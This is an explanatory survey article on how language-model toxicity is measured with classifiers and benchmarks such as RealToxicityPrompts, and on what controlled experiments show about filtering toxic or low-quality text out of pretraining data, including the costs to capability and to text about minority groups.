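# Toxicity as the best-measured effect of pretraining data on language model behaviour

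## Toxicity and how it is measured in language models

In research on language models, toxicity means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Language models learn from very large collections of text, much of it from the open web, and a small part of that text is toxic. The models produce toxic text too, sometimes when nobody has asked for it. Since about 2020, researchers have compared models trained on different text and counted how often their output is toxic. They have measured this connection between pretraining data and model behaviour more often than any other.

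### How a model learns to write toxic text

A language model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program generates text by drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating the process.

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. During pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of tokens and predicts each one from those before it. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next tokens more probable. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It can include supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers that developers have chosen, and preference optimisation, in which people or another model compare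 answers and the training makes the preferred kind more likely.

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to predict insults in the same way as any other text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, describe it as imitation of internet text, including offensive comments, falsehoods and buggy code. For each prediction, the model's penalty is −log of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose an insult follows a certain kind of opening 2 times in 100. If the model gives the insult a probability q, the average penalty is −0.02 log q − 0.98 log(1 − q), which is smallest when q is exactly 0.02. If q were 0, the penalty would be infinite the first time the insult appeared. Training therefore pushes the model towards writing the insult about as often as people did after openings of that kind.

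Real models only approximate this, because most openings never recur word for word and the model has to generalise from similar ones. How a program draws tokens also matters. Toxicity experiments commonly use nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up a set share of the probability, usually 90%.

### The definition and the classifiers

The definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that built a classifier called Perspective API to help publishers moderate online comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* gives the definition in nearly the same words. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) adopted it in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* to keep their numbers comparable with earlier work, but they gave two warnings. The first is that whether a sentence is toxic depends on who reads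 it, their culture and the context they infer, so people disagree about sarcasm and political anger. The second is that the definition covers only one kind of harm. It excludes a stereotype that shows up only as a pattern across thousands of outputs, and it would also exclude polite instructions for making a weapon.

Perspective API gives a piece of text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used a version that Jigsaw had trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Its AUC was 0.97, which means that it scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one 97% of the time. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a different model that Jigsaw developed later. This model processes text byte by byte instead of using a fixed vocabulary,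 which could leave out misspellings and emojis. Its labelled training data consisted of 38 million records from the service's own traffic.

The main open alternative is Detoxify, from the content-moderation company Unitary. Researchers can download Detoxify and run it on their own machines, whereas Perspective API runs only on Google's. Jigsaw had run three competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, but Unitary found that no entrant had released a trained model, as its team recounts in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*. Unitary therefore trained a model for each competition: one on Wikipedia comments, one on a collection of news-site comments called Civil Comments, and a multilingual one on both. According to the model card for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, up to 10 annotators rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard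 to say or not toxic.

### What a score means

A toxicity score is a probability, not a measure of how bad a text is. Perspective's explanation, quoted by a Detoxify user on GitHub, is that a comment like "You are an idiot" may score 0.8, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. A reply in the same thread said that Detoxify's scores are of the same kind. Welbl and colleagues likewise explain that a text scoring 0.7 is not more severely toxic than one scoring 0.5, because the higher score only reflects greater classifier confidence that the text is toxic.

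A text with a higher probability of being toxic can be less severe than one with a lower probability. Google Cloud's *Moderating text*, the documentation for a different classifier, compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first sentence might get the higher probability of being unsafe, although the second describes worse violence. Similarly, a mild insult that everybody recognises can score close to 1, while a coldly worded attack on an ethnic group may divide readers and score lower. Perspective API has a separate score for "severe toxicity", but that score is also a probability, in this case that a reader would see the text as severely toxic.

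A toxicity score estimates how likely readers are to object to a text, but it is easily mistaken for a measure of severity. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study on OpenAI's early model GPT-2, correctly calls the scores probabilities but in the same sentence labels the top of the scale "highly toxic". The mistake matters when comparing two models. If one model's average score is half the other's, readers would object to its output less often, but the remaining toxic text may be no milder.

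### The benchmarks

RealToxicityPrompts is a set of about 100,000 sentence openings for a model to continue. Gehman and colleagues took the sentences from a large corpus of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Toxic sentences are rare online, so they took 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They then cut every sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt. The classifier rated 21,744 prompts as toxic (above 0.5) and 77,272 as non-toxic, and studies usually report results for the two groups separately. A model writes up to 20 tokens after each prompt, and the classifier scores only what the model wrote.

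At least a third of the "non-toxic" prompts are the openings of sentences that scored as toxic in full, since about half of the original sentences scored 0.5 or more but only about 22% of the prompts did. A model that has learned how such sentences tend to continue will often complete them with toxic text. *GLaM* (2021), a report on a Google language model, likewise attributes the high toxicity of the human-written continuations of mild prompts to the way the dataset was sampled.

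*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset that suits tests of toxicity recognition, the ability to tell toxic text from other text. Researchers usually test this ability after fine-tuning a model on labelled examples. To build the dataset, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, write 274,186 statements about 13 demographic groups, half of them toxic and half benign. They collected example sentences for each group and showed GPT-3 a handful at a time so that it would write more of the same kind. For 14,174 of the statements, they also steered GPT-3 towards wording that a toxicity classifier would get wrong. Of all the statements, 98.2% contain no slurs or profanity, so a classifier cannot rely on spotting bad words. Toxicity recognition is separate from toxic generation, the production of toxic text, and a model can be good at recognising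 toxic text while writing very little of it.

### Why the published figures look so high

Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations for every prompt and summed up the scores in two metrics, which most later studies have kept.

Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. If 24 continuations of a prompt score 0.05 and one scores 0.70, their average is about 0.08, but the prompt contributes 0.70 to the metric. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) reports a large gap for the multilingual model Aya 101, with an average score of 0.18 and an expected maximum of 0.38 in languages with plentiful text.

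Probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores above 0.5. This figure is the most likely to mislead a newcomer, because it can be high even when nearly all continuations are harmless. If each continuation independently has a 2% chance of being toxic, the model's probability of toxicity is 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%.

The number of draws does most of the work, as the same calculation shows for other values:

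| Chance that one continuation is toxic | At least one in 5 | At least one in 25 | At least one in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 40% | 87% |
| 5% | 23% | 72% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 93% | over 99.9% |

Figures from studies with different numbers of draws are therefore not comparable. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, note that HELM, a widely used benchmark from Stanford University, draws 5 continuations per prompt instead of 25. HELM's main metric is the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that are toxic, which would be 2% in the worked example. The table also shows that the 25-draw metric becomes less sensitive as it approaches 100%. Halving the toxicity rate per continuation from 2% to 1% cuts the published figure from 40% to 22%,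 but halving it from 20% to 10% lowers the figure only from 99.6% to 93%, even though the second change removes ten times as much toxic text.

Gehman and colleagues reported a probability of toxicity of 48% for GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts. If every prompt carried the same risk, 2.6% of continuations would be toxic. The true share is higher because the risk varies and some prompts lead to toxic text nearly every time, but it can't be calculated from this metric alone.

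Even specialist papers can confuse these quantities. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) describes toxicity probability as an average score across outputs. For Google's Gemma 7B on toxic prompts, it lists a toxicity probability of 98.41% and an expected maximum toxicity of 0.84. An average score cannot be higher than the expected maximum, so the 98.41% cannot be an average score. It is most likely the usual measure, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

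The worst of 25 continuations is still worth looking at, because a product with many users generates far more than 25 a day. *GLaM* notes that even 1 toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for an application. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), which proposes a method for controlling a model's output, still follows the convention of 25 continuations and a cutoff of 0.5.

### Why toxicity is easy to measure

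Toxicity can be measured with a classifier that takes very little compute to run, whereas most other kinds of bad behaviour in a language model need a human judge or an elaborate test. On the hardware that Gehman and colleagues used, GPT-2 took 0.2 seconds to generate each continuation, so generating all 2.5 million for the full benchmark one at a time would take less than six days. Welbl and colleagues collected human ratings for only 300 continuations per setting, with at least three annotators for each, and had to monitor the annotators' well-being because of what they were reading.

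Large samples make it possible to detect small differences in toxicity rates. If the true rate is 2%, an estimate from 10,000 unprompted samples has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points. With 300 samples, the standard error is about 0.8 points, which is too large to tell 2% from 3%.

The behaviour also appears in small base models. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-1 and the smallest GPT-2, each with roughly 117 million parameters, produced text scoring above 0.5 for toxicity within 100 unprompted samples. This makes controlled experiments affordable, because a research group can pretrain several small models that differ only in their data and compare them. The comparison would show nothing if the behaviour appeared only in the largest systems.

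Finally, the same classifier can score both the training text and the output. Gehman and colleagues ran Perspective API over GPT-2's training corpus and estimated that 4.3% of its documents were toxic; Welbl and colleagues put the figure for C4, another web corpus, at 0.6%. Using one classifier puts cause and effect on the same scale, but any errors it makes affect both measurements. Perspective API will go out of service on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

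Researchers disagree about what developers should do with the toxic text they find. One approach is to remove it before training, since models pick up toxicity from their pretraining data. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) offers a method for doing this. Korbak and colleagues would keep the text but label it, so that the model can learn from it without imitating it when it generates text. Others would add more toxic text, expecting this to give the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity and make it easier to correct after pretraining.

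## The case for removing toxic text before training

The simplest way to handle toxic text in a training corpus is to delete it. A base model imitates its training text, so one trained on fewer insults should produce fewer. Supporters of filtering add that a model that never learned toxic language has nothing to unlearn. Gehman and colleagues had already found that further training on clean text made a finished model less toxic. Welbl and colleagues reasoned that if clean text at the end of training helps a model forget what it learned earlier, developers should test filtering all of the training text from the beginning.

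Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that a model cannot generate information missing from its pretraining data unless someone supplies it later, through post-training or in the prompt. They consider post-training changes shallower because further training can undo them. Their claim about missing information works better for facts than for toxicity. A model is unlikely to produce an obscure fact it has never seen, but it can form a new insult by combining ordinary words.

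### Choosing documents with a language model

The crudest filters are blocklists, which remove every document containing a word from a list. They miss hateful pages that avoid the listed words and delete pages that use those words to explain or criticise them. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Helen Ngo and colleagues at the Canadian company Cohere proposed instead to measure how likely a hateful statement would be to follow each document.

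The researchers first trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 366 GB of unfiltered web text. They then wrote four "trigger phrases", short statements of the views they wanted to remove, such as "Antifa is anti-American". They appended each phrase to an excerpt from the beginning of each document and used the model to compute log p(t | d), the log-likelihood of the phrase t given the excerpt d. A racist phrase is much more probable after an excerpt from a white supremacist page than after one from a soup recipe. They removed a document if its highest score across the four phrases was above −4.0. If the scores are averages per token, as seems likely, this threshold corresponds to a probability of about 2% per token. It reduced the size of the corpus by 3.7%. Before applying this filter, they used a blocklist to remove slurs and explicit pages.

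Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, would have kept most of the documents this method removed, since a page can promote racism in polite language. The method also removed a lot of harmless text, including a newspaper's rules for reader comments, which asked people to be civil. Eleven Cohere employees read a sample and judged 9.4% of the documents proposed for removal to be harmful, against 0.7% of those proposed for keeping. Of the documents proposed for removal, 83% were benign and another 6% explained or argued against hateful views.

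Ngo and colleagues then compared four models with 355 million parameters each. They used Perspective API to score 5,000 continuations from each model. They also tested the models on LAMBADA, which requires a model to use the wider context of a passage to predict its last word.

| Training data | Maximum toxicity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.93 | 68.0% |
| Blocklist only | 0.88 | 62.2% |
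| Blocklist, then extra training on likelihood-filtered text | 0.80 | 61.9% |
| Blocklist and likelihood filter from the start | 0.78 | 67.5% |

The filtered data produced less toxic models, although these maximum scores can't safely be compared with the 25-continuation figures in other studies. The likelihood filter barely lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, while the blocklist alone lowered it by nearly six points. This is odd because the likelihood-filtered corpus is the blocklist-filtered corpus with more documents removed, and it is hard to see why removing more text would restore the lost accuracy. The blocklist also lowered accuracy in a smaller pair of models, with 128 million parameters, from 49.0% to 46.2%.

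The third row of the table is evidence on whether it is better for a model never to learn toxic language. Ngo and colleagues took the blocklist-filtered model and trained it for another 30,000 steps on the likelihood-filtered text. Its maximum toxicity fell to 0.80, within 0.02 of the model trained only on likelihood-filtered text. A gap that small means little in this experiment, because using one trigger phrase alone gave 0.75, lower than using all four, although four phrases should remove at least as much text as one. Switching to likelihood-filtered text late in training therefore reduced toxicity about as well as using it from the start, which had an advantage only in LAMBADA accuracy.

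The method also requires a fairly large filter model trained on unfiltered text. Ngo and colleagues tried filters with 128 million and 355 million parameters, but these did not reliably find the right documents.

### Filtering at three thresholds

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind tested how the effect changes as a filter becomes stricter. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and varied only the filtering. One model was trained on the whole corpus, and the others on versions without any document that Perspective API scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05.

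These thresholds are very strict. Even the mildest removed 15% of C4's documents, 25 times the share with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. The model trained without this filtering already produced fairly little toxic text, because the makers of C4 had applied a blocklist.

| Filter threshold | Documents kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
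| None | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 34.9% |

In the three prompt columns, the probability of toxicity falls at every step but one. The models differed only in their training data, so this is good evidence that the data caused the change. The strictest filter had an even larger effect when continuations could be up to 100 tokens long instead of 20, reducing the probability for toxic prompts from 0.86 to 0.24.

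The filtered models still wrote toxic text. With 20-token continuations, the model trained on the most strictly filtered data produced at least one toxic continuation for 41% of toxic prompts, although no document in that data had a toxicity score above 0.05. One possible reason is that the filter scored whole documents, so a long, mild page could pass even if it contained a toxic sentence. Another is that the model continues in the manner of the prompt, which is already toxic.

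Welbl and colleagues also tried filtering the output. A separate classifier checked up to four candidate continuations and let through the first that scored below 0.01, or the least toxic one if none did. For the model trained on all of C4, this lowered toxicity on toxic prompts to 0.31 without retraining, which is lower than the strictest data filter achieved on its own. Combining output filtering with data filtering lowered it further, to 0.16 with the mildest data filter and 0.08 with the strictest.

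### What filtering costs

The strictest filter made the model worse at predicting text in general. The model's loss, the average penalty per token, rose to roughly that of a model a third its size (417 million parameters) trained on all of C4. On LAMBADA, it scored 34.9%, below the smaller model's 41.9%. Human raters still found the filtered model's short samples almost as comprehensible and grammatical as those from the model trained without the filter.

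Some of the increase in loss is intended, because a model that gives toxic text a low probability has a high loss on it and rarely writes it. With the 0.2 threshold, most of the increase was on toxic text. Loss rose from 2.62 to 3.16 on documents scoring 0.5 or more, but only from 2.30 to 2.33 on documents scoring below 0.1. With the 0.05 threshold, loss on those clean documents rose to 2.47, so the model had also become worse at predicting text that nobody wanted to remove.

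Filtering also made toxicity slightly harder to recognise. When Welbl and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's internal representations, its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 0.78 to 0.73 under the strictest filter. Longpre and colleagues later found a similar trade-off in a larger comparison of filters.

### Whose language disappears

Filtering raised the loss more on text about some groups than others. Welbl and colleagues measured this on BOLD, a dataset that includes Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of different ethnic backgrounds. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more on sentences about women. It also raised the loss more on sentences about ethnic minorities than on those about European Americans.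 The increase was largest for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

Filtering also widened the gap between dialects. The unfiltered model already had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African-American English, against 4.77 on tweets in white-aligned English, probably because only 0.07% of C4's documents are in African-American English. The classifier is a likely cause of the widening, since Perspective API gave 27.9% of the African-American English tweets a score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the others. Low thresholds may make this worse, because Jigsaw had aimed its corrections for bias at the high scores that content moderators use, and a cutoff of 0.05 is far below those.

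A large gap in loss is evidence of bias, but serious bias can also produce only a small gap. Suppose an output filter accepts a text about some group only once in 100 million times, an acceptance rate ε of 10⁻⁸. Welbl and colleagues proved that the loss per token on a text of n tokens would rise by at most −ln(ε)/n. For a text of 500 tokens, the limit is 18.4/500, or about 0.04. The loss on text about the group would look nearly normal, even though the system would almost never write about the group. The proof covers filters on output, but a model that learned perfectly from documents filtered the same way would have the same probabilities.

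Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar harm from methods that developers apply after pretraining. They tested four on GPT-2: further training on non-toxic comments, two ways of steering generation away from toxicity, and picking the least toxic of ten outputs. One steering method multiplied perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before any intervention, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English, and the strongest setting of the other steering method raised that ratio to almost 400. Human judges also found that all the detoxified models tended to change the subject when a prompt was in African-American English.

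Xu and colleagues blame the labelled data. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for toxic language. Much real abuse targets minorities, so comments correctly labelled as toxic often contain the names of these groups. A classifier trained on such labels learns to treat the dialect and the names as signs of toxicity.

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, cite both studies as evidence about detoxifying training datasets, but only Welbl and colleagues filtered pretraining data. Xu and colleagues' results are indirect evidence, though a pretraining filter that relies on the same labels is likely to repeat the same mistakes.

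People can also use filters to remove views on purpose. Ngo and colleagues warned that someone could write trigger phrases to delete political opponents' speech. Ball and Hackemann cite a *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies begin by filtering out "problematic" information, such as text that incites subversion of state power. This is an objection to letting a few companies or governments choose the criteria, and it applies equally to filters for things other than toxicity.

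### Whether milder or better filters avoid the cost

A supporter of filtering can reply that most of the damage comes from extreme thresholds and biased classifiers. Welbl and colleagues themselves thought that less biased classifiers might avoid the trade-off, and their figures support the point about thresholds. Compared with no filtering, a threshold of 0.2 cut the probability of toxicity on toxic prompts by 24 points and lowered the LAMBADA score by 1.6 points. Tightening the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 cut the probability by another 22 points but lowered the LAMBADA score by another 13.6.

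Milder filters also remove less text about any group. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to English pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and counted the mentions of named people that each removed. Perspective API with a threshold of 0.8 removed between 0.11% and 0.13% of mentions in every group they studied. A classifier built with FastText, a text-classification tool, removed 0.3% of the mentions of Western men and 0.9% of those of Western women. Women lost the most under all five word-list and classifier filters. Pornography accounts for part of this, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions disappeared was pornographic actor.

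The losses are small in absolute terms, but they depend on the classifier. Another classifier, profanity-check, flagged only 36% of the sentences that FastText flagged. Stranisci and Hardmeier measured what filtering removes but did not train models on the remaining data, so their figures can't show how much worse a model would become at writing about women.

Some developers now try to classify text more accurately by checking it in two stages. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering out dangerous knowledge, a blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents from the last phase of training. Using a classifier to recheck the flagged documents reduced this to 4.96%. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a similar design for toxicity in post-training data. In its example settings, the tool accepts text that Detoxify scores below 0.1, rejects text above 0.5 and can send anything in between to a language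 model for a second check. A language model might recognise a dialect that a small classifier misreads, but someone would have to test that on the dialects in question.

### Filtering in open corpora since 2025

Several open projects still filter for toxicity, usually far less strictly than Welbl and colleagues did. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) used two FastText classifiers, trained on data from a Jigsaw competition, to filter a corpus of openly licensed text before training two models with 7 billion parameters on it. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes filtering web documents for harmful or adult content with a perplexity-based score, a method distantly related to that of Ngo and colleagues.

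*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) set aside 2.9 million documents, less than 1% of its Portuguese corpus, that scored above 3 on its own toxicity scale, and published them as a separate subset for research. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) filtered a much smaller dataset, removing passages of fiction that Detoxify scored above 0.6 for toxicity. The paper calls that threshold conservative, although it is three times the mildest one that Welbl and colleagues tried.

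*Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of Swiss open models, describes a toxicity filter for nine languages. For each language, the developers trained a classifier on documents that annotators had rated for five kinds of harm, such as religious bias or violence and abuse. They counted a document as toxic if any of its scores was above zero. They then removed the 5% of documents with the highest predicted toxicity in each language, regardless of how toxic that language's web pages were overall.

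The Apertus filter also has a large gap in its coverage of English. The developers did not apply it to code, mathematics or two collections of English web pages that a classifier had selected for educational value, because they considered these already filtered. In three of the five stages of training, the English web text came entirely from those two collections.

Other developers rely on quality filters. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the web text used to train OLMo 2, a fully open model, as the top 10% of pages according to a quality classifier, after simpler rules had removed obvious junk. It mentions no toxicity classifier, although developers had used one for Dolma, the training corpus for the first OLMo.

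A quality filter may be a poor substitute for a toxicity filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained one to prefer pages like those that Reddit users link to. It kept 55% of the test sentences but 69% of those that toxicity filters had flagged, so the share of flagged sentences in the remaining text rose by about a quarter. A version trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of the flagged ones. Both were simple classifiers, and the educational classifiers used to build the Apertus collections may do better.

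Closed models are harder to assess. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports, most of them from before 2025, and found that developers had lost interest in filtering pretraining data for harm and turned to post-training. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 mentioned no such filter, and the report on Google's Gemma described one only briefly and in general terms.

The open projects publish much more about their filters, but their data experiments mostly measure capability. The Common Pile team trained identical small models on its filtered corpus and on rival corpora, then compared them on tests of knowledge and common sense. The Apertus developers chose their data mixture by benchmark accuracy, and ran the first round of those experiments without their compliance filters. These comparisons cannot separate the effect of the toxicity filter from that of the other data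 preparation steps, and they do not measure toxic output. Evidence of how a filter changes a model's output still comes from controlled experiments with much smaller models than those in use today.

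## The case against a single filter: a controlled comparison of filters and sources

To test toxicity filters and other data choices, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They varied the toxicity, quality, sources and age of the training text one at a time. To their knowledge, this was the largest published study of its kind. They concluded that no filter suits every purpose, because some of the text that makes a model's output more toxic also makes the model better at other tasks.

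The comparison used two corpora, C4 and the Pile. The Pile is a collection of 22 sources that include books, Wikipedia, research papers and computer code. The copy of C4 still contained the pages that the original blocklist would have removed, so it held more toxic text than the version that Welbl and colleagues filtered.

### Removing the most toxic text, or the least

For the toxicity filters, the researchers removed every document that Perspective API scored above a threshold, and tried five thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. They also built an inverse filter, which removed the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores.

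They measured toxic generation in three ways. The first two were the probability of toxicity on the toxic and non-toxic halves of RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations per prompt. For the third, they used sentence templates that mention a gender, race or religion, which Google developed for its PaLM model. They drew 50 continuations per prompt and averaged the share that were toxic, so these figures are much lower.

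To measure toxicity recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples from ToxiGen, Social Bias Frames (which covers implied offensive stereotypes) and DynaHate (a deliberately difficult collection of hate speech). They also fine-tuned the models to answer questions and tested them on about 30 datasets. The last two columns below give the average change from the model trained on all of C4.

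| Text removed from C4 | Data kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Identity prompts | Recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | 87.8% | 49.6% | 4.8% | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 3.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 84.3% | 41.9% | 3.9% | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | 81.1% | 40.3% | 3.1% | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 71.3% | 34.8% | 2.4% | −1.6 | −1.2 |
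| Above 0.5 | 76% | 65.2% | 30.0% | 1.8% | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 55.0% | 19.8% | 1.2% | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Stricter filters reduced both toxic generation and toxicity recognition, while the inverse filter increased both. The pattern was the same on the Pile, where the strictest filter kept 60% of the data and lowered toxic generation by an average of 31% across the three tests and recognition by 2.7%.

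The original C4 blocklist reduced toxic generation about as much as Perspective API but removed more text. It removed 21% of this copy of C4 and cut toxic generation by 26%, while Perspective API with a threshold of 0.7 removed only 14% and cut toxic generation by 24%.

These thresholds aren't equivalent to those in the DeepMind experiments. A cutoff of 0.5 removed 24% of the data here, but Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6% of documents in their C4 scored that high. The lack of a blocklist for the data here probably explains much of the gap. It is safer to compare the two studies by the share of text removed than by threshold.

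The recognition losses look small next to the changes in toxic generation, partly because of the scale. Longpre and colleagues measured recognition by AUC, on which guessing scores 50, not 0. On the harder of two DynaHate test sets, the strictest filter lowered the C4 model's AUC from 84.2 to 75.6, a quarter of its advantage over guessing. The steep fall was limited to this model and the DynaHate tests. On ToxiGen, the same model fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. None of the milder filters lowered any C4 score by more than 3 points, and the Pile model that lost about as much text fell by less than 3 points on the harder DynaHate set.

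A supporter of filtering could reasonably choose the 0.7 threshold. It cut toxic continuations of the identity prompts by more than a third, which is well outside the margin of error, and the average losses in recognition and question answering were below 2%.

Fine-tuning could have hidden a larger difference between the models, since every model learned from the same examples of what counts as toxic. The training for each recognition dataset ran for 10,000 steps of 128 examples, and some of the gap remained. The effect of the data's age also survived fine-tuning. The researchers pretrained models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then fine-tuned and tested them on five tasks with dated examples, such as identifying the newspaper that published an article. Each year between the pretraining data and the test data lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, even when the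 fine-tuning examples came from the same period as the test data. A model with 20 million parameters showed almost no such effect.

Longpre and colleagues didn't test what a filtered model would do without fine-tuning, for example if a user asked it whether a comment was offensive. They suspected that the results would be similar.

### Why quality filters complicate the picture

Developers usually filter for quality as well as toxicity. Longpre and colleagues used the quality classifier Google built for PaLM and GLaM, a simple model that uses the words in a document to estimate how closely it resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Scores run from 0 (high quality) to 1 (low quality). They trained four models on data from which they had removed documents scoring above a threshold, using a different threshold for each, and a fifth on data from which they had removed the highest-quality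 text instead. The table reports toxic generation as the average percentage change across the three tests.

| Text removed from C4 | Data kept | Toxic generation | Recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quality (below 0.5) | 73% | +9.7 | −0.9 | −3.1 |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.975 | 91% | +7.3 | −0.1 | +2.5 |
| Above 0.95 | 84% | +10.4 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Above 0.9 | 73% | +11.1 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
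| Above 0.7 | 46% | +9.6 | +1.8 | +0.7 |

Removing low-quality text made the models better at answering questions and mostly better at recognising toxicity, but it made their output more toxic. (According to the caption of the appendix table, recognition got worse, but the table's figures contradict this.) Removing high-quality text also made the output more toxic, and it made the models worse at the other tasks.

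If every document had a place on a single scale from bad to good, removing the worst text and removing the best text could not both raise toxicity. If better text made a model less toxic, removing the worst would lower toxicity and removing the best would raise it. If better text made a model more toxic, the effects would be reversed. The toxicity filters don't fit a single scale either, since they removed supposedly bad text and lowered question-answering scores.

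The size of the increase is uncertain because Longpre and colleagues list two different results for unfiltered C4. The share of toxic continuations on the identity prompts is 3.9% in the list with the toxicity filters but 3.4% in the list with the quality filters. Measured against the first list, the four quality filters would have raised toxic generation by about 3% to 6% instead of 7% to 11%, and the inverse filter by about 4%. All five comparisons share one baseline, so an unusually low baseline would make all of them look like increases. The non-toxic prompts are better evidence because both lists give 41.8% for the unfiltered corpus, and all five filtered models scored between 44.0% and 46.0%.

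In the same tables, the strictest quality filter did about as well on toxicity recognition as the inverse toxicity filter. This weakens the paper's recommendation that developers who want a model to recognise toxicity use the inverse toxicity filter, on the grounds that it gave the best recognition on every dataset. The quality filter's AUC was 93.3 on Social Bias Frames, against 93.2 for the inverse toxicity filter, and 86.6 against 85.7 on the harder DynaHate set. Its probability of toxic output on non-toxic prompts was also lower, at 44.7% against 49.6%. With one model per condition this is only suggestive, but a developer may be able to improve recognition without accepting the largest increase in toxic output.

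### What a quality score ranks

A quality classifier can improve a model without measuring quality in any general sense. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, worked out why. Such a classifier learns to tell a small reference set of good text from ordinary web text. If it does this perfectly, its score for a document x is

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

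where p_ref and p_web are the probabilities of the document in the reference set and on the web. Suppose one document has a probability of 6 units in both. It scores 0.5. Another has 2 units in the reference set and 0.5 on the web, so it scores 0.8, although it is only a third as typical of the reference set. The classifier favours documents that are unlike the ordinary web, and those need not be the ones most like the good examples.

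Experiments with models of 350 million parameters confirmed this. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on a set of school science questions. But with most reference sets, it eventually made the models worse at predicting the reference text itself, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered data.

Nait Saada and colleagues then tested whether the scores form a proper scale. They defined one dataset as cleaner than another if training on it gives better predictions even on the dirtier text. Corpora they made with different proportions of documents in scrambled word order mostly fit this definition, but corpora they sorted by quality score did not. They concluded that the score mostly reflects similarity of style or subject. They didn't measure toxicity, but a score of this kind gives no reason to expect that a well-written page full of insults would rank low.

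Longpre and colleagues' results are similarly puzzling on subject matter. The quality classifier gave low scores to biomedical papers, academic papers and code, probably because they look so little like Wikipedia or a novel. Yet the mildest quality filter helped most with academic and biomedical questions, raising test scores by 6.4 and 6.1. Performance on questions about books fell under every quality filter, although books are among the classifier's own examples of good text. The books result comes from a single dataset, NarrativeQA, and may not hold for books in general.

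### Whether the smaller corpus explains the losses

Filtering also shrinks the corpus, and Longpre and colleagues concede that this may be why toxicity filters lowered the question-answering scores. If so, the removed toxic text had no special value, and a developer could replace it with more clean text.

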